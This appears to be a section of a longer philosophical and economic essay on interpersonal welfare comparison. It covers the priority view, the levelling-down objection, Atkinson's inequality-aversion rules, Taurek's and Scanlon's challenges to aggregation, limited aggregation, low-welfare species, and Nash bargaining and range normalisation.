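Egalitarians, in Parfit's main sense, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. They must also value welfare, because someone who cared only about equality would not mind whether everyone was equally well off or equally badly off. On what Parfit called the priority view, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", regardless of how they compare with others. He used the analogy of mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. Likewise, on this view, helping the disabled child would matter just as much if he had no healthy sibling.

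Bentham had also argued for helping the poor, but his reason was that a pound brings them more happiness than it brings the rich. Parfit's claim is about benefits of equal size. In his figures, a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Without that assumption, he noted, we could not ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He did not think that differences in how well off people are could be precise, even in principle, and he meant his figures to show only that the healthy child had much more at stake and that the disabled child would be much worse off either way.

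Egalitarians and prioritarians have different reasons for preferring equality in what Parfit called the Divided World, where half of humanity lives on each side of an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 145. Egalitarians who prefer the second outcome have to say that inequality is bad even when the two groups do not know of each other and it cannot affect them. Prioritarians can prefer the second outcome simply because people at 100 are worse off than they might have been.

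### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove an inequality between them and the blind. Egalitarians need not recommend this, but they seem committed to saying that it would be better in one way, even though it would help nobody. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. The priority view avoids the objection because it sees nothing good in a loss to the better off that benefits no one.

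Moderate egalitarians answer that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that this misses the point, since the objection is to the claim that levelling down is good in any way. Others say that inequality is bad for the people who are worse off. This implies that Europeans before 1492 were harmed if people in America, whom they knew nothing about, were better off.

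A better reply is that an outcome can be good in some way without being good for anyone, as when wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve or someone keeps a promise. Parfit grants this but still finds it hard to believe that shared misfortune is an example. The egalitarian Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, find it clear that levelling down removes an unfairness. By 2012 Parfit considered the objection forceful but not decisive. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one thinks unfairness can be bad when it harms nobody, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

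Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by treating inequality as a wrong that somebody commits rather than as a bad state of affairs. But then they have no complaint about inequality in the Divided World, where nobody caused it, or about differences in natural talent.

The two views can nevertheless rank every outcome the same way. Under the square-root rule, one person at 100 and another at 200 are together as well off as two people at 145.7 each. Their total of 300 therefore counts as only 291.4, and we can treat the difference of 8.6 as a measure of the inequality between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) reports a theorem that any prioritarian rule can be rewritten this way, as total welfare minus some measure of inequality. If the person at 200 falls to 100, the total drops by 100 and the 8.6 disappears. An egalitarian counts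 the 8.6 as a gain in fairness that is outweighed by the loss of welfare, while a prioritarian regards it as a by-product of the arithmetic. They will make the same choices as long as they know the outcomes for certain.

### How much priority

Economists call the transfer condition from the theorems of the 1970s the Pigou–Dalton condition, after two British economists who discussed such transfers of income. Suppose four people have welfare levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5. Taking 3 units from the first and giving 3 to the second leaves 7, 5, 25 and 5. Under the condition, this is an improvement. Ranked by total welfare, the two distributions are equally good, because both add up to 42. To apply the condition, we must know that the first person is better off than the second and that her loss equals his gain, so a dispute about their units is also a dispute about which transfers the condition covers.

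Pigou–Dalton does not determine how much priority the worse off should have. The usual way to set it comes from the British economist Anthony Atkinson, who in 1970 proposed a family of rules for comparing distributions of income. Sen argued three years later for applying such rules to welfare instead. They add up

g(W) = W^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

over all individuals, where γ is a positive number that measures aversion to inequality. When γ is 1, g is the logarithm, which gives the same ranking as the Nash product with a baseline of 0. This is the power form that the theorem on ratio scales singled out, and the square-root rule is the case where γ is ½. A small gain to someone at level W has a weight of 1/W^γ. The table gives these weights relative to a person at 16.

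| Welfare level | Weight if γ = ½ | Weight if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 256 |

These differences matter even in the example that made the priority view famous. With γ at ½, Nagel's family should move to the suburb, because the square roots of the children's welfare total 8 there and 7.63 in the city. With γ at 2, the city is better, at −0.150 against −0.151. The answer switches when γ is just below 1.9, so a parent can believe in priority, accept all of Parfit's figures and still choose the suburb. The square-root rule also narrowly prefers the unequal outcome in the Divided World, which it ranks as equal to everyone having 145.7, while the equal outcome gives everyone 145. Parfit acknowledged that the priority view does not specify how much weight to give the worse off, and that we have to use our judgement.

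### Where the zero point lies

These weights depend on ratios of welfare levels, so they depend on where zero is. If γ is ½, someone at 4 has 1.58 times the weight of someone at 10. If we subtract 3 from everyone's welfare, the same two people are at 1 and 7, and the worse-off person has 2.65 times the weight of the other. That is why the square-root rule switched from option A to option B when we subtracted 3 from the numbers for Ann, Bo and Cy, even though nobody's gain or loss had changed.

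Adler, who prefers Atkinson's family to other prioritarian rules, acknowledges that it cannot properly handle welfare below zero. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows how serious this is if zero means a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. With γ at ½, a single person below zero leaves the total undefined, because negative numbers have no real square root. With γ at 3, making such a person's life even worse raises the total, so the rule counts it as an improvement. With γ at ⅔, the total can also rise when welfare is taken from the worst off and given to someone better off. Moving one unit from a person at −8 to a person at −1 raises it from −9 to about −6.2.

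Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life at which we could set zero instead, since more suffering could always be added. If we set zero separately for each decision, at the lowest level anyone might reach, then adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose two equally miserable people could each gain 1 unit, or one of them could gain 3. If their present level is zero, the square-root rule ranks helping both higher, by 2 to 1.73. Adding a third option that makes both people 100 units worse off lowers the zero by 100 units. The first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule now ranks helping only one higher, by 20.15 to 20.10.

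Nebel concludes that we should reject Atkinson's rules. Unlike them, his own rule with exponential penalties works when welfare is below zero, but only if people can agree on the unit it uses to measure welfare.

### When the exchange rate is disputed

If Bo feels everything twice as strongly, he has more at stake but is also better off, and both matter under a prioritarian rule. In Atkinson's family, doubling Bo's numbers doubles each of his gains and divides its weight by 2^γ. Each gain's contribution to the total is therefore multiplied by 2^(1 − γ), which is 1.41 if γ is ½, 1 if γ is 1, and ½ if γ is 2.

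The same correction can therefore push two prioritarians in opposite directions. Doubling Bo's numbers moved the square-root rule from A to B, the option Bo prefers. A planner with γ at 2 switches from B to A, which now scores −0.4750 against −0.4762 for B, because Bo would now be the best off of the three under B and needs help less. Whether arguing that Bo feels things strongly helps him depends on how much priority the planner gives to the worse off.

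The utility monster gives the same result on a larger scale. Suppose we divide 100 units of resources between a monster that gets 9 units of welfare from each unit and a human who gets 1.

| Rule | Monster's share | Human's share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 100 | 0 |
| Priority with γ = ½ | 90 | 10 |
| Priority with γ = 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Priority with γ = 2 | 25 | 75 |
| Leximin | 10 | 90 |

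Mild priority doesn't answer most of Nozick's objection, since the monster still gets nine tenths of the resources. If the monster's rate turns out to be 1 rather than 9, the prioritarian rules and leximin all divide the resources equally. The monster then loses 40 units if γ is ½ and gains 25 if γ is 2. Only the rule with γ at 1 gives the same shares at both rates.

### Priority under risk

If people's utilities from gambles measure their welfare, Harsanyi's theorem implies that a prioritarian must give up either expected utility for the planner or the Pareto condition for gambles. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, turned this conflict into an objection to the priority view. They later restated the objection with a version of Nagel's example, in which Cathy is an only child with an even chance of developing a disability, and her parents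 must choose where to live before they know whether she will.

| | Cathy healthy | Cathy disabled | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 |

Cathy's prospects are better in the suburb, but a prioritarian who looks at how she will actually end up gives more weight to the rise from 30 to 39 than to the rise from 60 to 70, and so chooses the city. This is ex post priority, which weights the welfare in each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this choice goes against the interests of the only person affected. If Cathy's parents choose the suburb and she becomes disabled, they can tell her that they did the best they could for her with what they knew. Parents of two children, one already known to be disabled, could not say this to the disabled child, for whom the suburb was never a good prospect.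 Otsuka (2012), in *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, distinguishes this objection from a second, that prioritarians ignore whether different people have competing claims.

Ex ante priority first averages each person's possible levels of welfare, and then gives more weight to people whose prospects are worse. Under this view, Cathy should go to the suburb. To test it, Otsuka and Voorhoeve add two two-child families in which every child has the same prospects as Cathy. In one family exactly one child will become disabled, and in the other both will or neither will. They compare both kinds of priority with an egalitarian rule that finds, for each outcome, the equal level of welfare that would be just as good, and then averages these levels. Under this rule, welfare levels of 60 and 39 might be as good as 47 each, and 70 and 30 as good as 45 each.

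| | Ex post priority | Ex ante priority | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy alone | City | Suburb | Suburb |
| One of two children disabled | City | Suburb | City |
| Both children disabled or neither | City | Suburb | Suburb |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the egalitarian rule is right in all three cases, because the suburb helps a better-off child at the expense of a worse-off one only in the middle case. They add a concern for equality in people's prospects, to cover cases where one child bears a risk so that another can benefit. But their verdict in the middle case also goes against both children's interests as the parents can judge them beforehand. So they cannot reject ex post priority merely for choosing the option with worse prospects for everyone.

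Parfit presses this point with Tom, who is equally likely to be very badly off or very well off. We can choose a benefit that would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, or one that would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. A second version adds Ted, whose luck will be the opposite of Tom's, and leaves Tom's own prospects unchanged. Suppose Tom turns out badly off and could fairly complain, in the version with Ted, that we should have protected him. Parfit asks why he could not make the same complaint when he is alone. Otsuka answers that expected utility is a guide for people who have nothing better to go on. With Ted present, we know before we choose that one of them will be badly off, and that with full information we should help whichever one it is. When Tom is alone, the choice we should make with full information depends on how his luck turns out. This is a difference between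 the cases, but it matters only to someone who already thinks the gamble is fair to Tom when he is alone.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, does not share that intuition. The 2009 paper described a person who might develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, and is indifferent between treatment for the first and treatment for the second. Porter finds it quite natural for a stranger to choose the treatment that might save her from being bedridden, because helping her matters more if she is severely ill. Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, also defends ex post priority. He accepts that it violates the Pareto and Pigou–Dalton conditions as applied to people's prospects, but thinks a policymaker should satisfy them for outcomes and rank policies by their expected moral value.

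The objection also depends on how we measure welfare. Otsuka and Voorhoeve stipulate that the numbers come from gambles, so the suburb is better for Cathy by definition. If we measured welfare another way, as Sen proposed, and her utility were the square root of her welfare, the city would be the better prospect for her, by 7.00 to 6.92. The square-root rule would then agree with Harsanyi's sum. To disagree with Harsanyi, a prioritarian must therefore say that benefits to the worse off matter more even after we have allowed for all the caution that is good for them.

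### Priority that changes with the level of welfare

In Atkinson's family, halving everyone's welfare never changes a ranking. But Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, argue that hospitals reasonably change their priorities when conditions worsen. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a disaster they give priority to those most likely to survive, as New York's guidelines for ventilators in a pandemic recommend.

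A simple switch between maximising average welfare and protecting the worst off can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 20 and 60 per cent, and the only ventilator would raise either patient's chance by half. Giving it to the stronger patient results in chances of 20 and 90 per cent, and giving it to the weaker results in 30 and 60. The planner maximises the average in a crisis, defined as welfare below 40 per cent, and otherwise protects the worst off. If there is a crisis, she gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, which makes the average 55 per cent, so there is no crisis. If there is no crisis, she gives it to the weaker patient. Welfare is then measured by the worst-off patient's chance, which is 30 per cent, so there is a crisis.

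Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the level of welfare which sets the rule also be the level that the rule produces. In their simplest version, overall welfare v must satisfy

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum,

so the worst-off patient counts for more as v rises. Solving for v gives average/(1 + average − minimum). Suppose one policy gives two equal groups of patients survival chances of 40 and 100 per cent, and another gives both groups 60 per cent. The equal policy scores 0.60 and the unequal one 0.54. If all the chances fall by half, the equal policy scores 0.300 and the unequal one 0.304, so the planner now accepts the inequality.

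They also characterise the opposite kind of rule, which gives the worst off more priority as overall welfare falls, and cite governments that shifted school spending towards vulnerable pupils in a crisis. Morreau and Weymark's planner similarly follows the sum in good times and protects the worst off in bad ones. The idea that priority should depend on how well off people are therefore leaves open whether it should rise or fall as overall welfare falls, and hospitals and schools seem to have chosen differently.

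Both kinds of rule also need a more definite scale than Atkinson's. Survival chances run from 0 to 100 per cent, so halving them has a clear meaning. If the numbers for welfare in general were halved, a planner would first have to rule out that only the unit had changed, the ambiguity that Morreau and Weymark pointed out.

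## 1977 to 2026: whether many small interests can outweigh one large one

Giving extra weight to the worse off does not stop small losses from adding up. Suppose that dying takes a person's welfare from 100 to 0, and a mild headache takes it from 100 to 99.99. Under the utilitarian sum, preventing just over 10,000 headaches is better than preventing one death. Under the square-root rule, the number is about 20,000. Under leximin, no number of headaches outweighs one death, but a million cases of paralysis don't outweigh it either. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up different people's losses at all.

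### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines that he has a drug that six people need to survive. David needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would save the five, because five deaths seem worse than one. Taurek asks who they would be worse for. Each of the six has most to lose from his own death, and nobody would lose five lives. If Taurek had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

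Taurek would treat objects differently. If a fire threatened five valuable objects in one room and one in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and being alone does not make David's loss mean any less to David. Taurek says the same about pain. Minor headaches spread across a crowd do not add up to a migraine for anyone, so he compares your pain with that of any one person in the crowd.

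Taurek's objection differs from Robbins's, because Taurek compares people's losses freely and allows that he would help a person who stood to lose far more than another. He denies only that the sum of several people's losses is a loss to anyone. A utilitarian can agree with that and still think the numbers matter. Each of the five deaths is a reason to help, and five such reasons can be stronger than one even though no single person suffers all five losses.

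Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it, and Taurek thinks a third party may take David's side in the same way. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that this reasoning implies more than Taurek concludes. Suppose we could easily save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The second stranger would be allowed to save his own arm, so on Taurek's view it can't be true that we ought to save the life. Most people would think that we ought to, and an obvious difference is that the second stranger would have to give up his own arm to save the life, while we would give up nothing.

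In a footnote, Taurek admits that his view is harder to apply when the groups overlap. Suppose one option saves only Ann, a second saves Ann and Bo, and a third saves only Cy. He would presumably toss a coin between the first and the third, and between the second and the third. If tossing a coin meant that the options were equally good, the first and second would also be equally good, even though the second saves Bo too and leaves nobody worse off. Taurek can reply that he never calls outcomes equally good, but then he has no overall ranking of them. *Don’t Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices.

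### Comparing claims one pair at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thought we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people would agree.

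Scanlon's verdict follows from his moral theory, contractualism. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only to what the principle would mean for a single individual, and no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. More generally, pairwise comparison means comparing each person's claim with each competing claim, one at a time, and satisfying the strongest.

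The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Parfit's that makes pairwise comparison look wrong. Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can extend Blue's life to 70, or extend everyone's to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, and each of the others would lose only 5 under the first, so pairwise comparison favours Blue, even though the others would lose five million years of life in total. Parfit thought we should often side with someone like Jones because he would otherwise be so much worse off. That is an argument for giving priority to the worse off, not against adding interests together. But the priority would have to be very strong to outweigh the interests of an unlimited number of viewers.

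Pairwise comparison can also produce cycles. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* compares two distributions of welfare, labelled X and Y here, that differ only in who gets what. Z is a third distribution of the same kind.

| | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) notes that an impartial observer would naturally call X and Y equally good. If the strongest individual claim decides, however, Y is better than X, because Tom gains 2 in the move from X to Y while Dick and Harriet lose only 1 each. By the same reasoning, Dick's claim makes Z better than Y, and Harriet's makes X better than Z.

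In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on adding claims a mistake. He still holds that a person may reject a principle only because of her own stake, but thinks she must consider everyone's reasons on the other side. Suppose the tide is rising around one swimmer on a rock and two on another, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. The lone swimmer's reason to be saved balances that of one of the two. The other's reason is left over, so the lone swimmer can't reasonably reject a principle that tells the rescuer to save the two.

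To keep his verdict about Jones, Scanlon argues that the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to that decision. A broadcaster should consider how many people are watching when it schedules maintenance, because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match. That duty lapses when a man is in agony, so the viewers' interests are not added up. On this account, whether an interest is relevant depends on how the people are related and what is being decided, as well as on how much each has at stake. Scanlon has no general theory of relevance. He concedes that deciding which interests are relevant is broadly a moral question, and that his moral theory therefore explains less.

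### Limited aggregation

Another approach makes relevance depend on the strength of the claims. Enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, on this view, but no number of headaches can. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined the approach, and Voorhoeve (2014) developed it in detail in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, states the rule in three steps.

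1. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help, and the worse off she would be before that gain.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list, 64 per cent agreed with this rule that many cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but many headaches cannot. Another 31 per cent would let neither outweigh a death, and only 4 per cent would let both. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, even of philosophers. The result at least shows that this combination of answers appeals to people beyond the few who defend it in print.

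Voorhoeve decides which claims are strong enough by using the kind of permission that Taurek relied on. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about himself as much as morality allows and about strangers as little as it allows, could still put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone facing paralysis may use his own resources to save himself rather than a dying stranger, but someone facing a headache may not. Taurek concluded that a third party could side with the person whose claim is weaker, whereas Voorhoeve concludes only that we should count that person's claim, which is much easier to accept.

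The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems spend money on minor ailments while people die of serious ones. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes become serious, as when an untreated cold leads to a dangerous lung infection, and that people may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them. Where the two kinds of treatment do compete, he thinks public opinion supports his view. In 1990, Oregon officials recommended putting tooth capping ahead of appendicitis treatment on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. But people who simply give great priority to the dying would also be outraged, so the reaction is weak evidence for a threshold.

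### One death, twenty legs and ten thousand headaches

Suppose a hospital can afford only one of three treatments, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Treatment prevents | People helped | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The loss of a leg | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| A month of severe headaches | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

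Each leg claim is a tenth as strong as the claim to life, so the legs count against the death and outweigh it by 2,000 to 1,000. Each headache claim is a tenth as strong as a leg claim, so the headaches count against the legs and easily outweigh them. But a headache claim is only a hundredth as strong as the claim to life, which is too weak to count against it, so we should prevent the death rather than the headaches. These three results form a cycle like the one Condorcet found in majority voting.

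If all three treatments are available, the dying patient has the strongest claim, so the headaches do not count and the hospital should save the legs. If the dying patient's treatment then becomes unavailable, the headaches count again and the hospital should treat them instead. This violates a common condition on rational choice, that an option chosen from a longer list should still be chosen when unchosen options are removed.

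Critics including Parfit, Alastair Norcross and John Halstead find this perplexing. A hospital that did not know whether it could still save the dying patient would have a reason to find out, even though it would not save her either way. And if she deserves respect, saving somebody else's leg is an odd way to show it.

Voorhoeve answers with a case about a spare room. You may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because taking one in would be generous beyond your duty. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may no longer keep the flat to yourself, but you may give the room to the asylum seeker, because helping them is a great enough good to excuse breaking the promise. The friend's request changes what you may do even though you will not grant it, and you would have a reason to check whether he had made it. In the same way, the dying patient's claim rules out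 treating the headaches but not saving the legs.

The analogy shows that a choice can reasonably depend on an option nobody takes. It is less convincing for an impartial manager than for someone weighing her own comfort against a promise, because the manager has no personal stake and is deciding only which group has the better case. Even if the reply succeeds, limited aggregation determines what to choose from a given list but, unlike the sum and leximin, does not rank the options overall.

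### The comparisons that remain

None of these views avoids the dispute over units. When we say that Jones has more at stake than any viewer, we are comparing his loss with theirs. But pairwise comparison needs less information than the sum, as the example of Ann, Bo and Cy shows. In the original move from A to B, Ann loses 6, Bo gains 2 and Cy gains 3. If claims depend only on the size of the gain or loss, Ann's is the strongest, so we should choose A. Doubling Bo's numbers raises his gain to 4, which is still less than Ann's loss. The sum favors B once one of Bo's units counts as more than 1.5 of Ann's, but pairwise comparison favors B only above 3. The two advisers who disagreed about whether the rate was 1 or 2 would therefore both choose A under pairwise comparison.

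Pairwise comparison requires only a ranking of gains and losses across people. Scanlon asks for even less, noting that contractualism needs yes-or-no answers about whether one reason is sufficient against certain others, whereas utilitarianism needs to compare amounts of happiness. But someone who thinks there is no fact about how Bo's gain compares with Ann's loss also can't say whose claim is stronger. And Robbins's high-caste man, who said he got ten times as much satisfaction from his income, could use the same factor to make his small loss the strongest claim.

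Limited aggregation does much less to reduce the comparisons of welfare we need. To add relevant claims, we must know how strong each one is, and because strength depends on how badly off people are, we must compare levels of welfare as well as gains. We can estimate strength roughly only for claims far below the threshold. A headache claim counts for nothing against a claim to life, whether it is a hundredth or a thousandth as strong.

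Near the threshold, a small error in the strength of a claim can reverse the decision. If each headache claim in the hospital's table had a strength of 49, all 10,000 would count for nothing against the death. At 50, they would all count, and their total of 500,000 would outweigh the death's 1,000. Under the sum, the same correction would raise their total by only about 2 per cent. The threshold protects the dying patient from a very large number of small claims, but it makes her treatment depend on an exact exchange rate between headaches and death, which nobody knows.

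### Animals with small welfare ranges

Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks what relevance tests imply for animals. A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have, and Lohmar measures it over a lifetime. He calls a species low-welfare if its range is several orders of magnitude smaller than the human range, for instance less than 0.1 per cent of it. He thinks this is particularly plausible for invertebrates, if they have any welfare at all. Fischer (2023), in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, estimates ranges for eleven farmed species from how intense their pleasures and pains could be compared with ours, without counting how long they live.

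The most we can do for a bee is to raise it from the bottom of its welfare range to the top, which is a tiny benefit by human standards. If small benefits are irrelevant when much larger ones are at stake, no number of bees could outweigh one human life, for the same reason that no number of headaches could.

Lohmar tests this reasoning on an imaginary species whose welfare range is far larger than ours. Suppose we could give one of its members a benefit a million times larger than the largest possible human benefit, or give the largest human benefit to a billion people. The people would gain a thousand times as much in total, yet under the relevance test we would have to ignore them. This is harder to accept than Nozick's utility monster, which at least gains more than everyone else loses. We could avoid the result by setting a threshold that human lives pass and bees' lives do not, but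 Lohmar finds that suspiciously convenient, and the other species would presumably set its threshold just above us.

Lohmar adds an argument from fairness. Almost any money we might spend on animals could instead save human lives through an effective charity. If no benefit to bees can outweigh a human life, we should never spend anything on them, however many we could help and however cheaply. It might even be better to save the minute it takes to let a bee out of a room, since spare minutes add up. Lohmar compares this with saving one healthy person rather than any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, which would plainly be unfair.

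Lohmar's argument from empathy starts from the animal's own position. A bee's life may be short and its pleasures faint, but that life is all it has. Bees may be unable to think about what matters to them, so Lohmar asks what view would be appropriate for a creature with a bee's capacities. From that point of view, losing its life is not like having a headache. The argument shows that a loss can be large for the animal without being large compared with ours, but his opponents dispute whether being large for the animal matters morally. Lohmar himself says that neither argument is decisive. A contractualist could also deny that fairness covers bees, because contractualism as Scanlon describes it applies only to rational beings, although Scanlon thinks animals' suffering gives us moral reasons of another kind.

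Lohmar proposes to measure benefits both by their absolute size and by their size relative to the range of welfare the recipient is capable of. Relative size alone would not work, because it would require us to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache. This would hold even if curing one person's headache were as large a benefit in absolute terms as saving the bee's life, since the headache would be a minute part of a human range. On his combined principle, a benefit is relevant if it is large enough in either way. Bees' lives can outweigh a human life because of their relative size, and headaches can outweigh bees' lives because of their absolute size. Headaches can't outweigh a human life, because they are too small in both ways. Relative size depends on the individual's range, not the species', so curing headaches could be relevant to saving a life if the patients had an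 extremely limited capacity for welfare.

The combined principle leads to the same kind of cycle as the hospital's threshold. Suppose a headache and a bee's life each count as 1 unit, a human life counts as 10,000, and we add up relevant benefits. Then saving 20,000 bees is better than saving one person, and curing 30,000 headaches is better than saving the bees, but saving the person is better than curing the headaches. A defender would have to say, as Voorhoeve does, that what we should choose depends on which options we have.

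We can measure a benefit against the individual's own range without an exchange rate. A bee that would die at once without help stands to lose nearly everything it could have had, whatever a unit of its welfare is worth in units of ours. This is enough to make the bee's life relevant, but we need an exchange rate to work out how many bees outweigh a person. If a bee's range is a ten-thousandth of ours, it takes a little over 10,000 bees, and if it is a millionth, a little over a million. Lohmar assumes that we can compare ranges at least roughly, for example by saying that one is at least a thousand times as large as another.

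## 1950 to 2026: rules that set each person's scale from that person's own preferences

Lohmar measures a benefit partly against the range of welfare that its recipient is capable of, which requires no exchange rate between individuals. Several aggregation rules measure every gain and loss in a similar way. They start from a person's preferences over gambles, which don't determine the unit of her utility scale, and then set the unit by some feature of those preferences, such as the gap between her best and worst options. These rules don't require us to find out how strongly Bo feels, but each still implies an exchange rate between Bo's units and Ann's, and that rate depends on which feature we use and which options we list.

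### Nash's bargaining product

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash asked what agreement two people should reach when both know what utility they will get if the talks fail. He set four conditions. No other feasible outcome may be better for one person without being worse for the other. Multiplying either person's utilities by a positive number must not change the agreement. People in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Removing outcomes that they did not choose must not change the agreement. This last condition often goes by the same name as Arrow's independence condition, which concerns people's preferences rather than the list of options.

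The only solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. We can show this by rescaling both people's utilities so that disagreement gives each of them 0 and the outcome with the largest product gives each of them 1. No feasible outcome can then have utilities totalling more than 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise (1, 1), would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. If every pair of utilities totalling at most 2 were available, the two people would be in symmetrical positions and would have to choose (1, 1). Removing the unavailable pairs eliminates only outcomes they did not choose, so they must still choose (1, 1).

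Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare the product with two rivals in a case equivalent to dividing £100. Fay's utility is proportional to her money. Gus's utility is his money raised to the power 0.4, so he is more cautious about gambles. If neither gets anything without an agreement, the product gives Gus about £29. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's 1975 solution gives each person the same fraction of the highest utility they could get, which gives Gus £35. Maximising the sum of those fractions gives him £22. Rescaling his utilities changes none of these amounts, so the differences come from the rules alone.

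In bargaining, each person's baseline is what that person gets if no deal is reached, and people with a better fallback do better. With every baseline at 0, option B had a higher product than option A, 168 to 160. If Ann's baseline is 1 instead, A's product is 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 and B's is 3 × 6 × 7 = 126, so Ann's preferred option wins although nobody's welfare under A or B has changed. A planner who is not brokering a deal may see no reason to reward Ann for her fallback, and then needs another baseline. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura used an imaginary state that is among the worst for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. The ranking then depends on how each person would gamble between ordinary life and death.

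If gambles are allowed, the product also ranks a coin toss between A and B above both. The toss gives Ann, Bo and Cy expected utilities of 7, 5 and 5.5, with a product of 192.5. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, rejects such a preference, as Harsanyi did in his dispute with Diamond, and adds a test in which an arbitrator tosses the coin in secret, so that nobody can take comfort from it. If the toss no longer seems better than choosing A or B outright, its appeal came from how people feel about the procedure, and those feelings belong in their utilities. This will not persuade someone who thinks Bo is owed a chance even if he never learns he had one.

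### Giving everyone the same range

Range normalisation replaces a person's utility u(x) for an option x with

(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)),

so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. Relative utilitarianism adds up the results, which settles the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is that society may respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another, which Arrow's independence condition excludes.

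Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule more simply. They look at the rate at which a planner trades one person's chance of getting their best option, rather than their worst, for another person's. They require this rate to depend only on those two people's preferences, so the planner cannot give someone extra weight for having unusual tastes. They also require the planner to treat people alike and not to discount tastes that she thinks are bad. They offer these conditions as a description of how a planner might choose and do not defend them as moral principles.

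The rule's result for Ann, Bo and Cy depends on whether a third option, C, is on the list. C gives them 4, 0 and 0, and nobody prefers it to A or B.

| Options listed | Option | Ann | Bo | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 2.24 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only two options, range normalisation gives one vote to everyone who has a preference, so B wins by majority. Adding C stretches Bo's range from 2 to 6 and Cy's from 3 to 7, while Ann's stays at 6, and A wins instead. One of Bo's units counted as three of Ann's before C was added, but counts as only one afterwards. Two advisers who disagree about Bo's exchange rate could therefore both appeal to range normalisation, and whoever draws up the list of options could decide between them.

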